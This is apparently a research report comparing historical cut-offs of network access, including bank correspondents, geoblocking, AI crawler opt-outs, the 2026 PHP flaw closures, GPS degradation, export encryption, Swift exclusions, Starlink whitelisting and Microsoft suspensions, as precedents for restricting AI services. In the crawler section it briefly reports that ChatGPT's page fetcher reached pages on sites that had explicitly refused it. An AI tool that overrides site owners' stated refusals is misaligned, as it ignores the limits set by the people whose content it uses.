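The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators, and ABA Banking Journal (2018) is an American trade magazine. WOCCU, the World Council of Credit Unions, was passing on figures from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements. The rows do not form one series. ABA Banking Journal gives a fall of 4.1 per cent for 2017 alone, which is too small to explain the difference between 6 per cent and more than 20 per cent, so the counts must differ in method or coverage, though all of them show a decline. A loss of 25 per cent over nine years averages about 3 per cent a year, slow enough that few customers would have noticed it in any single year.

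Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* put the worldwide fall in correspondents at 22 per cent, with losses in every region, the sharpest in Latin America and the mildest in North America. An earlier review, the CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, found that the remaining business was increasingly concentrated but that most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active relationships. Losing a quarter of 100 relationships is an inconvenience, but a small country that started with five is at much greater risk if it loses two.

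The number of payments still rose by 2 per cent in 2020, and their value by 7 per cent, while relationships fell by 4 per cent, according to WOCCU. Part of this growth may not be real, because ABA Banking Journal points out that more messages could mean longer chains. If a bank loses its direct correspondent and pays through two others, one payment generates an extra message. Total traffic can therefore rise while people at the edge of a network get slower and more expensive service. Usage figures for AI models could mislead in the same way if excluded customers reached the models through resellers.

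Whether money-laundering rules or low profits led correspondent banks to withdraw is still disputed. The best evidence for the rules comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who found that correspondents had withdrawn most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance. If banks had only been dropping unprofitable business, the quality of a country's controls should have mattered less. Borchert and colleagues found in *Broken Relationships* that when local banks in emerging Europe lost correspondents as enforcement against financial crime became stricter, the banks' corporate customers exported less and replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales.

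Low profits may also explain the withdrawal, since correspondent banking has thin margins and banks became more careful about their use of capital after the 2008 financial crisis. The two explanations are connected because stricter rules turn small accounts into loss-makers, as in the vetting calculation for AI customers. Banks plausibly judged which countries were risky based on the rules, and dropped customers there who brought in too little revenue to justify the checks. If so, cheaper checks would bring some of these customers back, while relaxing the rules might do little for those who were barely profitable to begin with.

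The losses have slowed but have not reversed. The CPMI's review of the 2019 figures reported a slower decline. After a dip early in the pandemic, the trend steadied during 2020, though the total for that year was still lower than in 2019.

### Websites that block whole countries

A website can refuse visitors from a country by looking up where their internet addresses are registered, a practice known as geoblocking. Owners do it to comply with sanctions or local law, to avoid customers they can't ship to, or to stop attacks. Most don't need to write code. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that keeps copies of pages close to visitors and filters hostile traffic, and the larger networks offer country blocking as a setting.

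McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) made the first large measurement of geoblocking in *403 Forbidden*. They requested about 8,000 of the world's most popular sites through home internet connections in 177 countries, three times per site and country. When a page announced a block, they tried another 20 times and kept the result only if the block appeared in at least 80 per cent of attempts. In the median country, geoblocking made three of the sites unavailable. It made 71 unavailable in Syria and nearly as many in Iran, Sudan and Cuba, and all four countries were under American sanctions. In a wider sample of sites that used one of several large delivery or hosting companies, 4.4 per cent blocked at least one country. These counts are too low because the method missed sites that let a connection time out or removed a feature without saying why.

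Hosting companies accounted for much of the blocking. Google's App Engine, a service for running web applications, turned away visitors from sanctioned countries on behalf of all its customers, and 40.7 per cent of the popular sites on it were unavailable somewhere. The equivalent figure for Cloudflare, which left the choice to each customer, was 3.1 per cent.

Some website owners began blocking countries once a software error at Cloudflare made it easy. Cloudflare normally reserved full country blocks for its Enterprise customers, but the error made them available to all customers from April to August 2018. By July, 1.72 per cent of sites on its free plan were blocking at least one country, compared with 37 per cent of Enterprise sites. The free-plan rate is notable despite being much lower, because free sites are far more numerous and their owners had had only about three months to find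 a setting that they weren't supposed to have.

Enterprise customers most often blocked North Korea, probably because of sanctions, since the country has few internet users and poses little other risk to a company. Free customers most often blocked China and Russia, probably because of attacks or unwanted traffic. Cloudflare withdrew the blocking feature from its cheaper plans in August. McDonald and colleagues concluded that site owners make fairly free use of tools that harshly restrict access, and that companies should limit who gets these tools.

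Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger shock. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops anti-censorship software, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) found that 286 popular domains, or 3.26 per cent, blocked all their Russian test connections in May 2022. Cloudflare served 87 of them. Four years earlier, McDonald and colleagues had found that only seven of the 10,000 most popular sites both used Cloudflare and blocked Russia. The studies used different lists of sites and somewhat different methods, but these are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

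Governments also block foreign visitors from their websites. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 places in November 2025. From Shanghai, 91.3 per cent loaded normally, compared with 46.7 per cent from the Netherlands. Most of the difference came from connections that timed out, and Brussee found several signs that congestion inside China's network, rather than a policy, was the cause. About 10 per cent of the sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors.

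Particular provinces and cities imposed the blocks, with no sign of a national order. Officials who run government websites can fail their annual assessment over a single leak or security breach, but nobody assesses whether foreigners can read the pages. Officials can therefore protect their careers by blocking foreigners, without hurting their assessment. Brussee calls this evidence circumstantial, since few offices explain why they block. Still, the same incentive could affect a compliance officer at an AI company, who may be blamed for one dangerous customer but never hears about the harmless ones turned away.

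Reversals of geoblocking are hard to detect because few studies test the same sites more than once. McDonald and colleagues found one South African retailer that blocked visitors from 33 countries but had apparently stopped when they checked several days later. Brussee found the opposite trend in China, where the Supreme People's Court briefly blocked foreign visitors to its Chinese-language site in November 2022 and has blocked them continuously since September 2023. Anhui province also tried blocking on and off before making it permanent.

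### Websites that close to AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Site owners use a public file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. Search engines have followed these files for decades, although nothing forces them to. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how sites could opt out. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 125,000 sites mentioned GPTBot in their files by the end of that month, 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November.

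Money and control over one's own work were the main motives in this case, and security played little part, so it matches restrictions on AI models less closely. It still shows how quickly independent owners can act once someone gives them an easy way to do it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how this affected three large public collections of training text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies of about 14,000 sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024, and weighted each site by the number of tokens (word fragments) it supplied. Sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose in a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among news sites in that group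 it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.

The most valuable sources therefore closed first, and they barred some developers more than others. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Owners had blocked the crawlers they had heard of, which Longpre and colleagues note favours developers whose crawlers are less well known.

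Later counts differ so much in what they cover that they can't give a single trend:

| When | Sites examined | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The most visited million | 10.6% |
| September 2025 | The most visited thousand | 25.2% |
| November 2026 | 71 million live sites | 4.8% |
| November 2026 | 6,368 popular sites with a readable robots.txt | 16.8% |

The 2025 figures come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), which also found that 55 per cent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, against under 4 per cent of those rated low. The figure of 16.8 per cent comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), which at first reported 25.2 per cent. It had counted sites that refused requests for their robots.txt with an error message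 as blocking every crawler. The correction, made four days later, removed a third of the apparent blocking.

Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026) reports a count of 71 million sites by the web research firm Piperic. Of the sites that blocked GPTBot, 71 per cent carried exactly the list that Cloudflare inserts when a customer turns on one setting. The list named 32 crawlers, including those that the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei use for their search engines. Some owners who wanted to keep their work out of AI training may have removed themselves from Chinese search without knowing it. Only about a million of the 3.5 million sites blocking GPTBot seem to have chosen for themselves which crawlers to block.

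In 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI training crawlers by default on new domains, according to *コンテンツ独立記念日から1年*, an anniversary post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on the company's Japanese blog. They say the policy is meant to create scarcity, because publishers who can withhold their pages can charge for them, and they count more than 50 deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including Le Monde and the Washington Post, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refused others.

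In July 2026 Cloudflare planned to go further, with a rule due on 15 September under which a site that refused AI training would also have turned away crawlers that served both training and search, including Google's (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*, 2026). It dropped that part of the plan and instead announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site refuse training and stay in search results (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). This was probably because site owners were much less willing to withdraw from a service that brought them many readers than from one that brought them few. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training, but under 1 per cent refused search.

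Crawlers may also still visit sites that refuse them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* covers data from the first half of 2026 on programs that fetch a page when a user asks about it. ChatGPT's fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that explicitly refused it. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page.

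### The PHP scare

The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites whose language outsiders can identify. In August 2026 researchers at Calif, a security company, found serious flaws in it with the help of an AI model, and agreed with PHP's developers to keep them secret until a fix was ready. The details leaked in October, about two days early according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. In the worst case, an attacker could take over a server without a password. On 21 October the British and American cyber agencies told operators to install the fix or, if they couldn't, take their systems offline.

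Many operators closed services at once. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* lists Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among those that did so as a precaution. Finland's state IT provider suspended public government services, and local government sites in France went offline, according to Business Today's *What is PHP*. A Bengali explainer from Bigganchinta reports that the BBC closed several web portals. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws, much as sites in 1988 had cut themselves off from the emails that contained the fix. In the United States, the St. Louis Federal Reserve shut its popular economic data site. That closure was how the scare affected readers of Wolf Richter's financial blog, according to his *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*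 (2026).

Operators closed whole sites or single services, patched them and brought them back online. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the closures lasted hours or days. Journalists compiled lists of prominent sites, but no census comparable to the crawler studies exists, so the share of the web that went offline is unknown. The attacks are better documented. Richter quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who described thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that evening.

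Some experts later thought the threat was overblown. After about three weeks, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose control pages were exposed to the internet, and the flaws had proved difficult to exploit. This doesn't show whether the closures were a mistake, because they may have helped keep the number of break-ins low. Operators on 21 October also had to choose between a few hours offline and a possible takeover without knowing how hard the attack was.

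Other operators found a way to stay online. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the French hosting company centrally fixed more than six million customers' websites, with no action needed from the customers. The fix covered 15 versions of PHP, including eight for which PHP's developers had issued none. Site owners with an old version of PHP and no such host had fewer choices. Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations no longer had official support. The need to withdraw therefore depended heavily on who could get a repair quickly, and the same consideration applies to AI tools that find and fix flaws.

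### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, would deny that any of this is fragmentation. In *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) he reserves the word for a deliberate and lasting technical split that leaves networks unable to exchange data because they no longer share the same standards. He thinks network effects make such a split very unlikely, since whoever leaves loses contact with everyone who stays. Filters and blocked sites don't count as fragmentation, because the internet has always consisted of separately owned networks whose owners decide what traffic to accept. He sees what people call fragmentation as mostly "alignment", governments' attempt to make control over information match their borders.

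The cases support the technical part of his argument, because operators withdrew from particular people but left the shared standards alone. MILNET and the ARPANET kept compatible technology and exchanged mail after they separated. Gmail still uses the same basic mail protocol as the servers whose mail it rejects. Geoblocked sites, and sites closed to GPTBot, use the same protocols as the rest of the web. Even banks, which lie outside his subject, kept using a common message format while a quarter of their relationships disappeared. The PHP closures were far too short to count as evidence.

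Technical compatibility does not guarantee users access. In 2018, a student in Syria had a compatible connection, but 71 popular sites still blocked access. Mueller can fairly reply that this is a different problem and deserves a different name. But the narrower definition of fragmented AI access covers differences in what people can reach, so his argument gives no reason to expect AI services to stay equally open to everyone.

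His argument about network effects also applies poorly to AI services. Internet operators keep to shared standards because they fear losing contact with one another, and a similar fear explains why site owners who refused to allow AI training on their content would not give up appearing in search results. This fear does little to stop an AI provider from dropping customers, because its customers have few ties to one another.

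### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Who withdrew | Extent | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET split, 1983 | Fear of intruders | US military | 68 of 113 nodes | No |
| Morris worm, 1988 | A spreading worm | Defense agency, individual sites | Gateways between two networks | Within days, but firewalls spread |
| Email, 1990s onwards | Spam | Mail operators, later the largest providers | Open relays almost gone | No |
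| Correspondent banking, from 2011 | Penalties, cost of checks, thin margins | Large international banks | About 25% of relationships by 2020 | No, but slower |
| Geoblocking | Sanctions, attacks, war | Site owners, hosts, government offices | 4.4% of sampled sites in 2018 | Seldom observed |
| AI crawlers, from 2023 | OpenAI's naming of GPTBot | Publishers, Cloudflare's customers | 4.8% of sites in November 2026 | In part, through licences |
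| PHP scare, 2026 | Leaked flaws | Governments, companies, charities | Not counted | Within hours or days |

Withdrawals seem to have ended only when the danger had a clear end. The Defense Communications Agency could reopen its gateways once the worm was under control, and a website could return once its owner had installed the fix. Spam, money laundering and scraping have no clear end, and restrictions against them stayed. A provider that suspends an AI model over one repairable jailbreak can restore access after the repair. If it restricts a model because of what the model can do, no patch will remove the danger, and the restriction is likely to last unless someone sets a date or a condition for lifting it.

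Most of the lasting withdrawals were also partial, and intermediaries did much to spread them. Operators kept the connections they valued, such as mail between military and civilian networks or a place in Google's results, and cut those that brought them little. Blocklists, hosting companies' policies and Cloudflare settings then applied one decision to thousands of operators. If AI access follows the same course, cloud platforms and identity-checking companies may affect who gets served as much as the model providers' rules do.

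These cases were chosen because they involve withdrawal, so they cannot show how often security fears lead to it. Estimating that properly would mean starting from a list of security scares and counting how many operators closed anything. When the Log4Shell flaw affected a huge range of software in December 2021, for example, Quebec took nearly 4,000 government websites offline, while most operators elsewhere patched their systems and kept them running. Even within the cases here, the great majority of websites block neither a country nor a crawler.

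## Cut-offs in systems with one or a few controllers

Email operators and correspondent banks restricted access to their services piecemeal, over years, and hardly any reversed course. When one body controls a service, however, it can change everyone's access within days and restore it just as fast. The US government has done this with satellite navigation, and the European Union with interbank messaging. Private companies have done it with satellite internet and office software. Those who lost access, or feared losing it, often built or bought substitutes, some of which have now existed long enough to evaluate.

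### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast timed signals. A receiver works out its position from how long the signals of several satellites take to arrive. In the 1990s the Defense Department deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice it called selective availability. It varied the timing of the signals and put small errors into the satellites' orbit data. Military receivers had a security module that removed both. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a review by American scientific advisers, civilians got positions accurate to about 100 metres and the military to about 21 metres. Without selective availability, civilian positions would have been accurate to about 30 metres.

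The blurring was easy to get around. Two receivers near each other have almost the same error, so someone who knows a station's exact position can measure the error there and broadcast a correction. Companies already sold corrections that gave an accuracy of about a metre in most of the populated world. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning their own correction services, which would counteract the blurring applied by another part of the government.

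The Defense Department thought that enemies would mostly use the uncorrected signal, because corrections took more skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The Council's committee disagreed, expecting that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also install a correction station, which took less than an hour and was hard to detect. It preferred jamming the civilian signal where there was a threat. The blurring was also a nuisance to American soldiers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* recounts that the Pentagon switched it off during the Gulf War because many troops were carrying civilian receivers, some of which came from their families.

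Congress then pressed for an end to the blurring. The *Defense Authorization Conference Report* contained a ban on it after 1 May 1996, which would lapse if the Defense Secretary submitted a plan that included other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In a directive of March 1996, the president promised to stop the blurring by 2006. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) announced on 1 May that, on the Defense Secretary's recommendation, it would end that night. Threat assessments had found that this would do little harm to national security, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a chosen region. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) explains that all the satellites changed over within minutes of midnight and that nobody needed a new receiver.

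By then Europe had started work on a rival system, Galileo. EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*, an official summary of the European Commission's February 1999 proposal, gives several motives. Europe depended on a system it did not control, and the United States had refused for military reasons to share ownership or give Europe an effective role in running it. The Commission also wanted a share of a market it valued at €40 billion up to 2005. It expected to spend between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion on Galileo by 2008.

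The United States stopped blurring GPS signals 15 months after the Galileo proposal, but Europe carried on with the project. SpaceNews describes fear of an American shut-off as a driving political motive for Galileo from the beginning, although American officials kept insisting that a shut-off was inconceivable, except for local jamming in wartime. They also argued that an improved GPS would make Galileo unnecessary. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in 2004 that GPS was improving too slowly for that argument to be credible.

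Galileo opened to the public in 2016, almost 18 years after it was proposed. Belga's *ESA expands Galileo navigation system with two new satellites* reports that the EU credits it with accuracy of up to one metre, four times better than GPS. The European Space Agency's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) puts the number of smartphone users at more than five billion. Few of them chose Galileo, because phones combine signals from several systems and all phones sold in the EU now support it. Europe gained a backup, and hardly anyone had to give up GPS to use it.

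China's motives for building its own navigation system, BeiDou, are harder to establish. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan reports an unnamed retired officer's claim that China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1996 and lost track of the second and third because the United States denied it GPS. Selective availability couldn't have caused this, because the Defense Department could only apply it worldwide, but local jamming or a fault in the missiles might have. China had already approved its first navigation satellites in 1994. BeiDou reached full global coverage in 2020.

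According to a similar story, the United States refused India access to GPS during the Kargil war of 1999, but Lele, an Indian defence researcher, found no official information to support it. Europe, China and India all built their own navigation systems, apparently because the United States could cut them off from GPS, although there was no confirmed case of it doing so to any of them.

The GPS satellites kept the blurring feature after 2000, in case a later president wanted it. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study, had warned that the United States would lose economic and diplomatic benefits if it became an unreliable steward. In 2007 a government advisory board argued that putting the feature on the next generation of satellites would breed international mistrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That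 September the government decided to buy them without it, which made the decision of 2000 permanent, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website. This commitment was firmer because a president can break a promise more easily than refit satellites in orbit, but it came too late to affect Galileo, whose first test satellite was already flying.

### Encryption for export

Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition. That December, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved most commercial products to the Commerce Department's export rules but kept strict limits on what companies could sell abroad. Browser makers therefore offered two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners.

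Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in about 13 days. The same computer would take about 300 million billion billion times as long to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare computers to break the encryption on a browser session that used a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

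The government loosened the rules by adding approved groups of customers, much as AI providers now do. In September 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies supply banks in specified countries with encryption that used keys of any length. The government later added insurers, health organisations and online merchants. In January 2000, the Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) removed the need for most buyers to belong to an approved group. It let companies export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to non-government users everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism.

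Programmers outside the United States could write their own encryption software because the mathematics was public. In 1995, Eric Young released a free encryption library in Australia, where American rules did not apply. It grew into OpenSSL, which a large part of the web came to use. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, compares the American controls on encryption with those on AI and concludes that no government can put export controls on mathematics.

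South Korea went further and built a national system. Its officials thought 40-bit keys were too weak for banking, and browsers with full-strength encryption were not yet available, according to The Korea Times (2009). The country's information security agency developed its own 128-bit cipher, SEED, in about 15 months and announced it in 1998. The cipher was respectable, but the software that delivered it was poor. Customers had to install plug-ins, and after the Netscape browser declined, the only ones that still worked relied on Microsoft's ActiveX, which ran only in Internet Explorer.

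Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, treated the result as a natural experiment. They surveyed people who used Korean banks and banks elsewhere, and found that the Korean protections were significantly harder to use. Almost everyone in the country still used Internet Explorer. Regulators dropped the ActiveX requirement in 2010, ten years after the American limits ended, but banks were slow to follow. Palant (2023), a security researcher, thinks the American limits created a distrust of American security technology that lasted after they ended, and says South Korea still adds its own security layers on top of the standard ones.

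The weak ciphers also remained in use. Web servers and browsers had to support them in the 1990s so that the two versions could communicate, and many operators never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the route between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then sent a weak key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could work out the server's private key, for about $100 according to Threatpost, and impersonate the website.

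Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day for exposed servers. On 3 March, 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the weak keys. Repairs were quick, and the share had fallen to 6.5 per cent by a later scan. The popular sites still exposed on 10 March included those of the US Senate and the federal government's jobs service, so Americans were also at risk from a weakness their government had intended for foreigners.

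Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, used the same trick on a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two large prime numbers, so after a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about 70 seconds. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian argues that the export rules harmed people using modern encryption by badly weakening the design of the protocols.

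### Financial messaging

Swift is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. Its network carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't move the money itself. A bank that loses access to Swift has to find another way to send payment instructions to foreign banks, and those banks have to trust it.

On 15 March 2012 the Council of the European Union barred companies from providing financial messaging to Iranian banks under EU sanctions. As a Belgian company, Swift had to comply. Swift (2012) called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30. The ban took effect two days after the decision, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. Iranian traders fell back on exchange houses, gold and barter, which were slow and expensive.

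Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the EU would lift the messaging ban once international inspectors had verified that Iran had met its commitments. The inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and Swift (2016) began arranging for the Iranian banks to reconnect. The EU could reopen the network, but thousands of banks still decided separately whether to use it, and many large European banks refused Iranian business because they feared American penalties. In May 2016 John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, met bankers in London to assure them that legitimate trade was allowed, with little success. In November 2018, after the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, Swift suspended some Iranian banks again.

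The EU cut Russian banks off from Swift in stages. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it gave Swift ten days to disconnect seven banks. It did not cut off Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June, and it left Gazprombank connected because European companies were paying for gas through it. A government that controls a chokepoint can evidently tailor a cut-off to its own needs.

Russia had a substitute ready because Western politicians had already talked of excluding it from Swift when it annexed Crimea in 2014. The Russian central bank began work that year on its own messaging service, known by the Russian initials SPFS. Domestic payments continued when the cut-off came. SPFS is still small abroad, with 557 users at the start of 2024, including 159 foreign users from 20 countries, while Swift connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. In June 2024 the EU made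 it harder for SPFS to grow by forbidding European companies outside Russia to connect to it.

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, is larger than Russia's system and settles payments in Chinese currency as well as carrying messages. It handled about 8 million payments in 2024, worth about 175 trillion yuan, while Swift carries around 50 million messages a day. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since one payment can generate several messages, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Many CIPS participants still send their instructions through Swift. Russia and China were both able to build the technology within a few years, but persuading foreign banks to join has been slower, as one would expect of a service with strong network effects.

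### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has carried much of Ukraine's military communication since the first days of the 2022 invasion. SpaceX decides where the service works. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major escalation. He later also cited American sanctions on Crimea. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. SpaceX has also tried to stop Ukraine's forces from using the service on drones, according to *Russian drones use Starlink*.

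Ukraine's allies responded by paying for more control over satellite communications. In 2023, the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. In December 2024, the EU ordered about 290 satellites for its IRIS² network, with service planned for around 2030.

By 2024 Russian troops were also using Starlink. TechSpot reports that they had thousands of terminals, smuggled through Central Asia. SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia, but terminals began working as they neared the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian outlet. SpaceX therefore could not use location to tell the two armies apart, and The Washington Times (2026) notes that a general blackout would have cut off Ukraine's forces as well.

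Ukraine and SpaceX solved this in about a week by checking identity instead. By 31 January 2026 they had blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, which mainly affected drones. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a whitelist, under which only approved terminals would connect. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, soldiers registered through the army's battlefield management system, and civilians and companies through public service centres or a government website. On 5 February Ukraine announced that the Russians had lost access.

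The effect seems to have been real but is hard to measure. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* records that Russian military bloggers complained of a mass failure of terminals, which they had little reason to invent. A source in Ukraine's General Staff told reporters that Russian attacks had fallen in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). A spokesman for the southern front said drone attacks there had fallen by up to 15 per cent, though the weather changed and Russian units regrouped at the same time. Euromaidan Press linked the cut-off to the recapture of 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. Gains along this front are often uncertain, and *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), from the Polish research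 centre OSW, notes that some Ukrainian sources disputed reports of an advance just before that.

Russia had its own satellite terminals, Yamal and Express. *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia’s Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials considered them worse than Starlink and slow to supply in quantity, and said they needed much larger dishes that Ukrainian troops could easily spot and destroy. Two weeks after the cut-off, a Ukrainian officer told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that Russian drone pilots were passing on information by radio, which he could intercept. He still expected the Russians to expand their alternatives eventually.

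### Microsoft's customers

Two disputes in 2025 concerned office software, which companies rent as an online service much as they rent access to AI models. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and the US government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The two accounts are compatible if "the court" means the institution and not its prosecutor, but neither establishes who decided to disconnect Khan. That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package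 from a company owned by the German government.

In the second case, the EU imposed sanctions on 18 July 2025 on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, according to Nayara, Microsoft cut off its access to email and other services without notice. Nayara argued that no American or Indian law required this and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU's rules. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing the matter with the EU.

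RUSI points to Microsoft's promise, made that spring in its European Digital Commitments, to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. But a customer may be without the service while the lawsuit runs. The promise also covers only government orders, and by Nayara's account Microsoft acted out of caution, without an order.

### One controller compared with many

| Case | Who decided, and on what authority | Time to take effect | Substitute | How long it took, and how good it was |
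|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred GPS, ended 2000 | US president, defence policy | Minutes | Galileo | Almost 18 years; at least as accurate |
| Weak export encryption, 1990s | US officials, export law | Built into each product | South Korea's SEED | 15 months; sound cipher, poor software |
| Iranian banks, 2012 | EU Council, binding on Swift | Two days | Exchange houses, gold, barter | At once; slow and costly |
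| Russian banks, 2022 | EU Council, binding on Swift | Ten days | SPFS | Begun in 2014; works at home, small abroad |
| Starlink whitelist, 2026 | Ukraine's government and SpaceX | About a week | Yamal, Express, radio | Partly available; bulkier and less secure |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions according to Nayara | Four days | Rediff email | Days; adequate for email |

Cut-offs in these systems are almost always faster than the decline in correspondent banking, where a quarter of relationships disappeared over nine years. A slow decline gives users time to adjust, though they may not notice it. After a sudden cut-off, they know at once what they have lost, and so does everyone else who depends on the same controller.

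Sudden cut-offs were also easier to reverse, and for a wider range of reasons. Restrictions against spam and money laundering lasted because the dangers persisted. The US government lifted its restrictions on GPS and strong encryption even though enemies could still have used GPS in 2000 and criminals could still have used strong encryption. It could weigh the harm to its own companies and citizens against the protection the restrictions gave, which it had found to be poor. An email administrator or a bank's compliance officer does not see enough of the system to make that comparison.

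The substitutes remained after access was restored. Europe kept building Galileo after the United States stopped blurring GPS signals, and Korean banks kept their plug-ins long after Americans could sell them strong encryption. Security was not the only reason. Galileo was also expected to bring jobs and contracts, and banks and software suppliers that had built a system around plug-ins had their own interest in keeping it. Still, a government considering a cut-off should probably expect any substitutes it prompts to outlast it, and the GPS case suggests that the mere possibility of a cut-off can be enough to start work on them.

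### Where AI differs

GPS satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to everyone, with no means of blocking individual users. The Defense Department could therefore limit misuse only by degrading the signal for everyone with a civilian receiver, including some of its own soldiers. Complaints from these users helped end the practice. An AI provider can see each request and refuse a single task or close a single account. This allows much milder restrictions but also reduces the pressure to lift them, because a well-targeted restriction mostly hurts people who have no influence over whoever imposed it.

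Providers cannot yet restrict access that precisely by nationality, as the June 2026 order showed. The post on ISACA's website asks whether other providers will now build identity checks in advance. Starlink made the same change in a week. Before Ukraine had a register, SpaceX could sort terminals only by location and couldn't cut off the Russians without cutting off Ukraine. If AI providers collect similar records, the next order may be far easier to carry out and far less noticeable at home.

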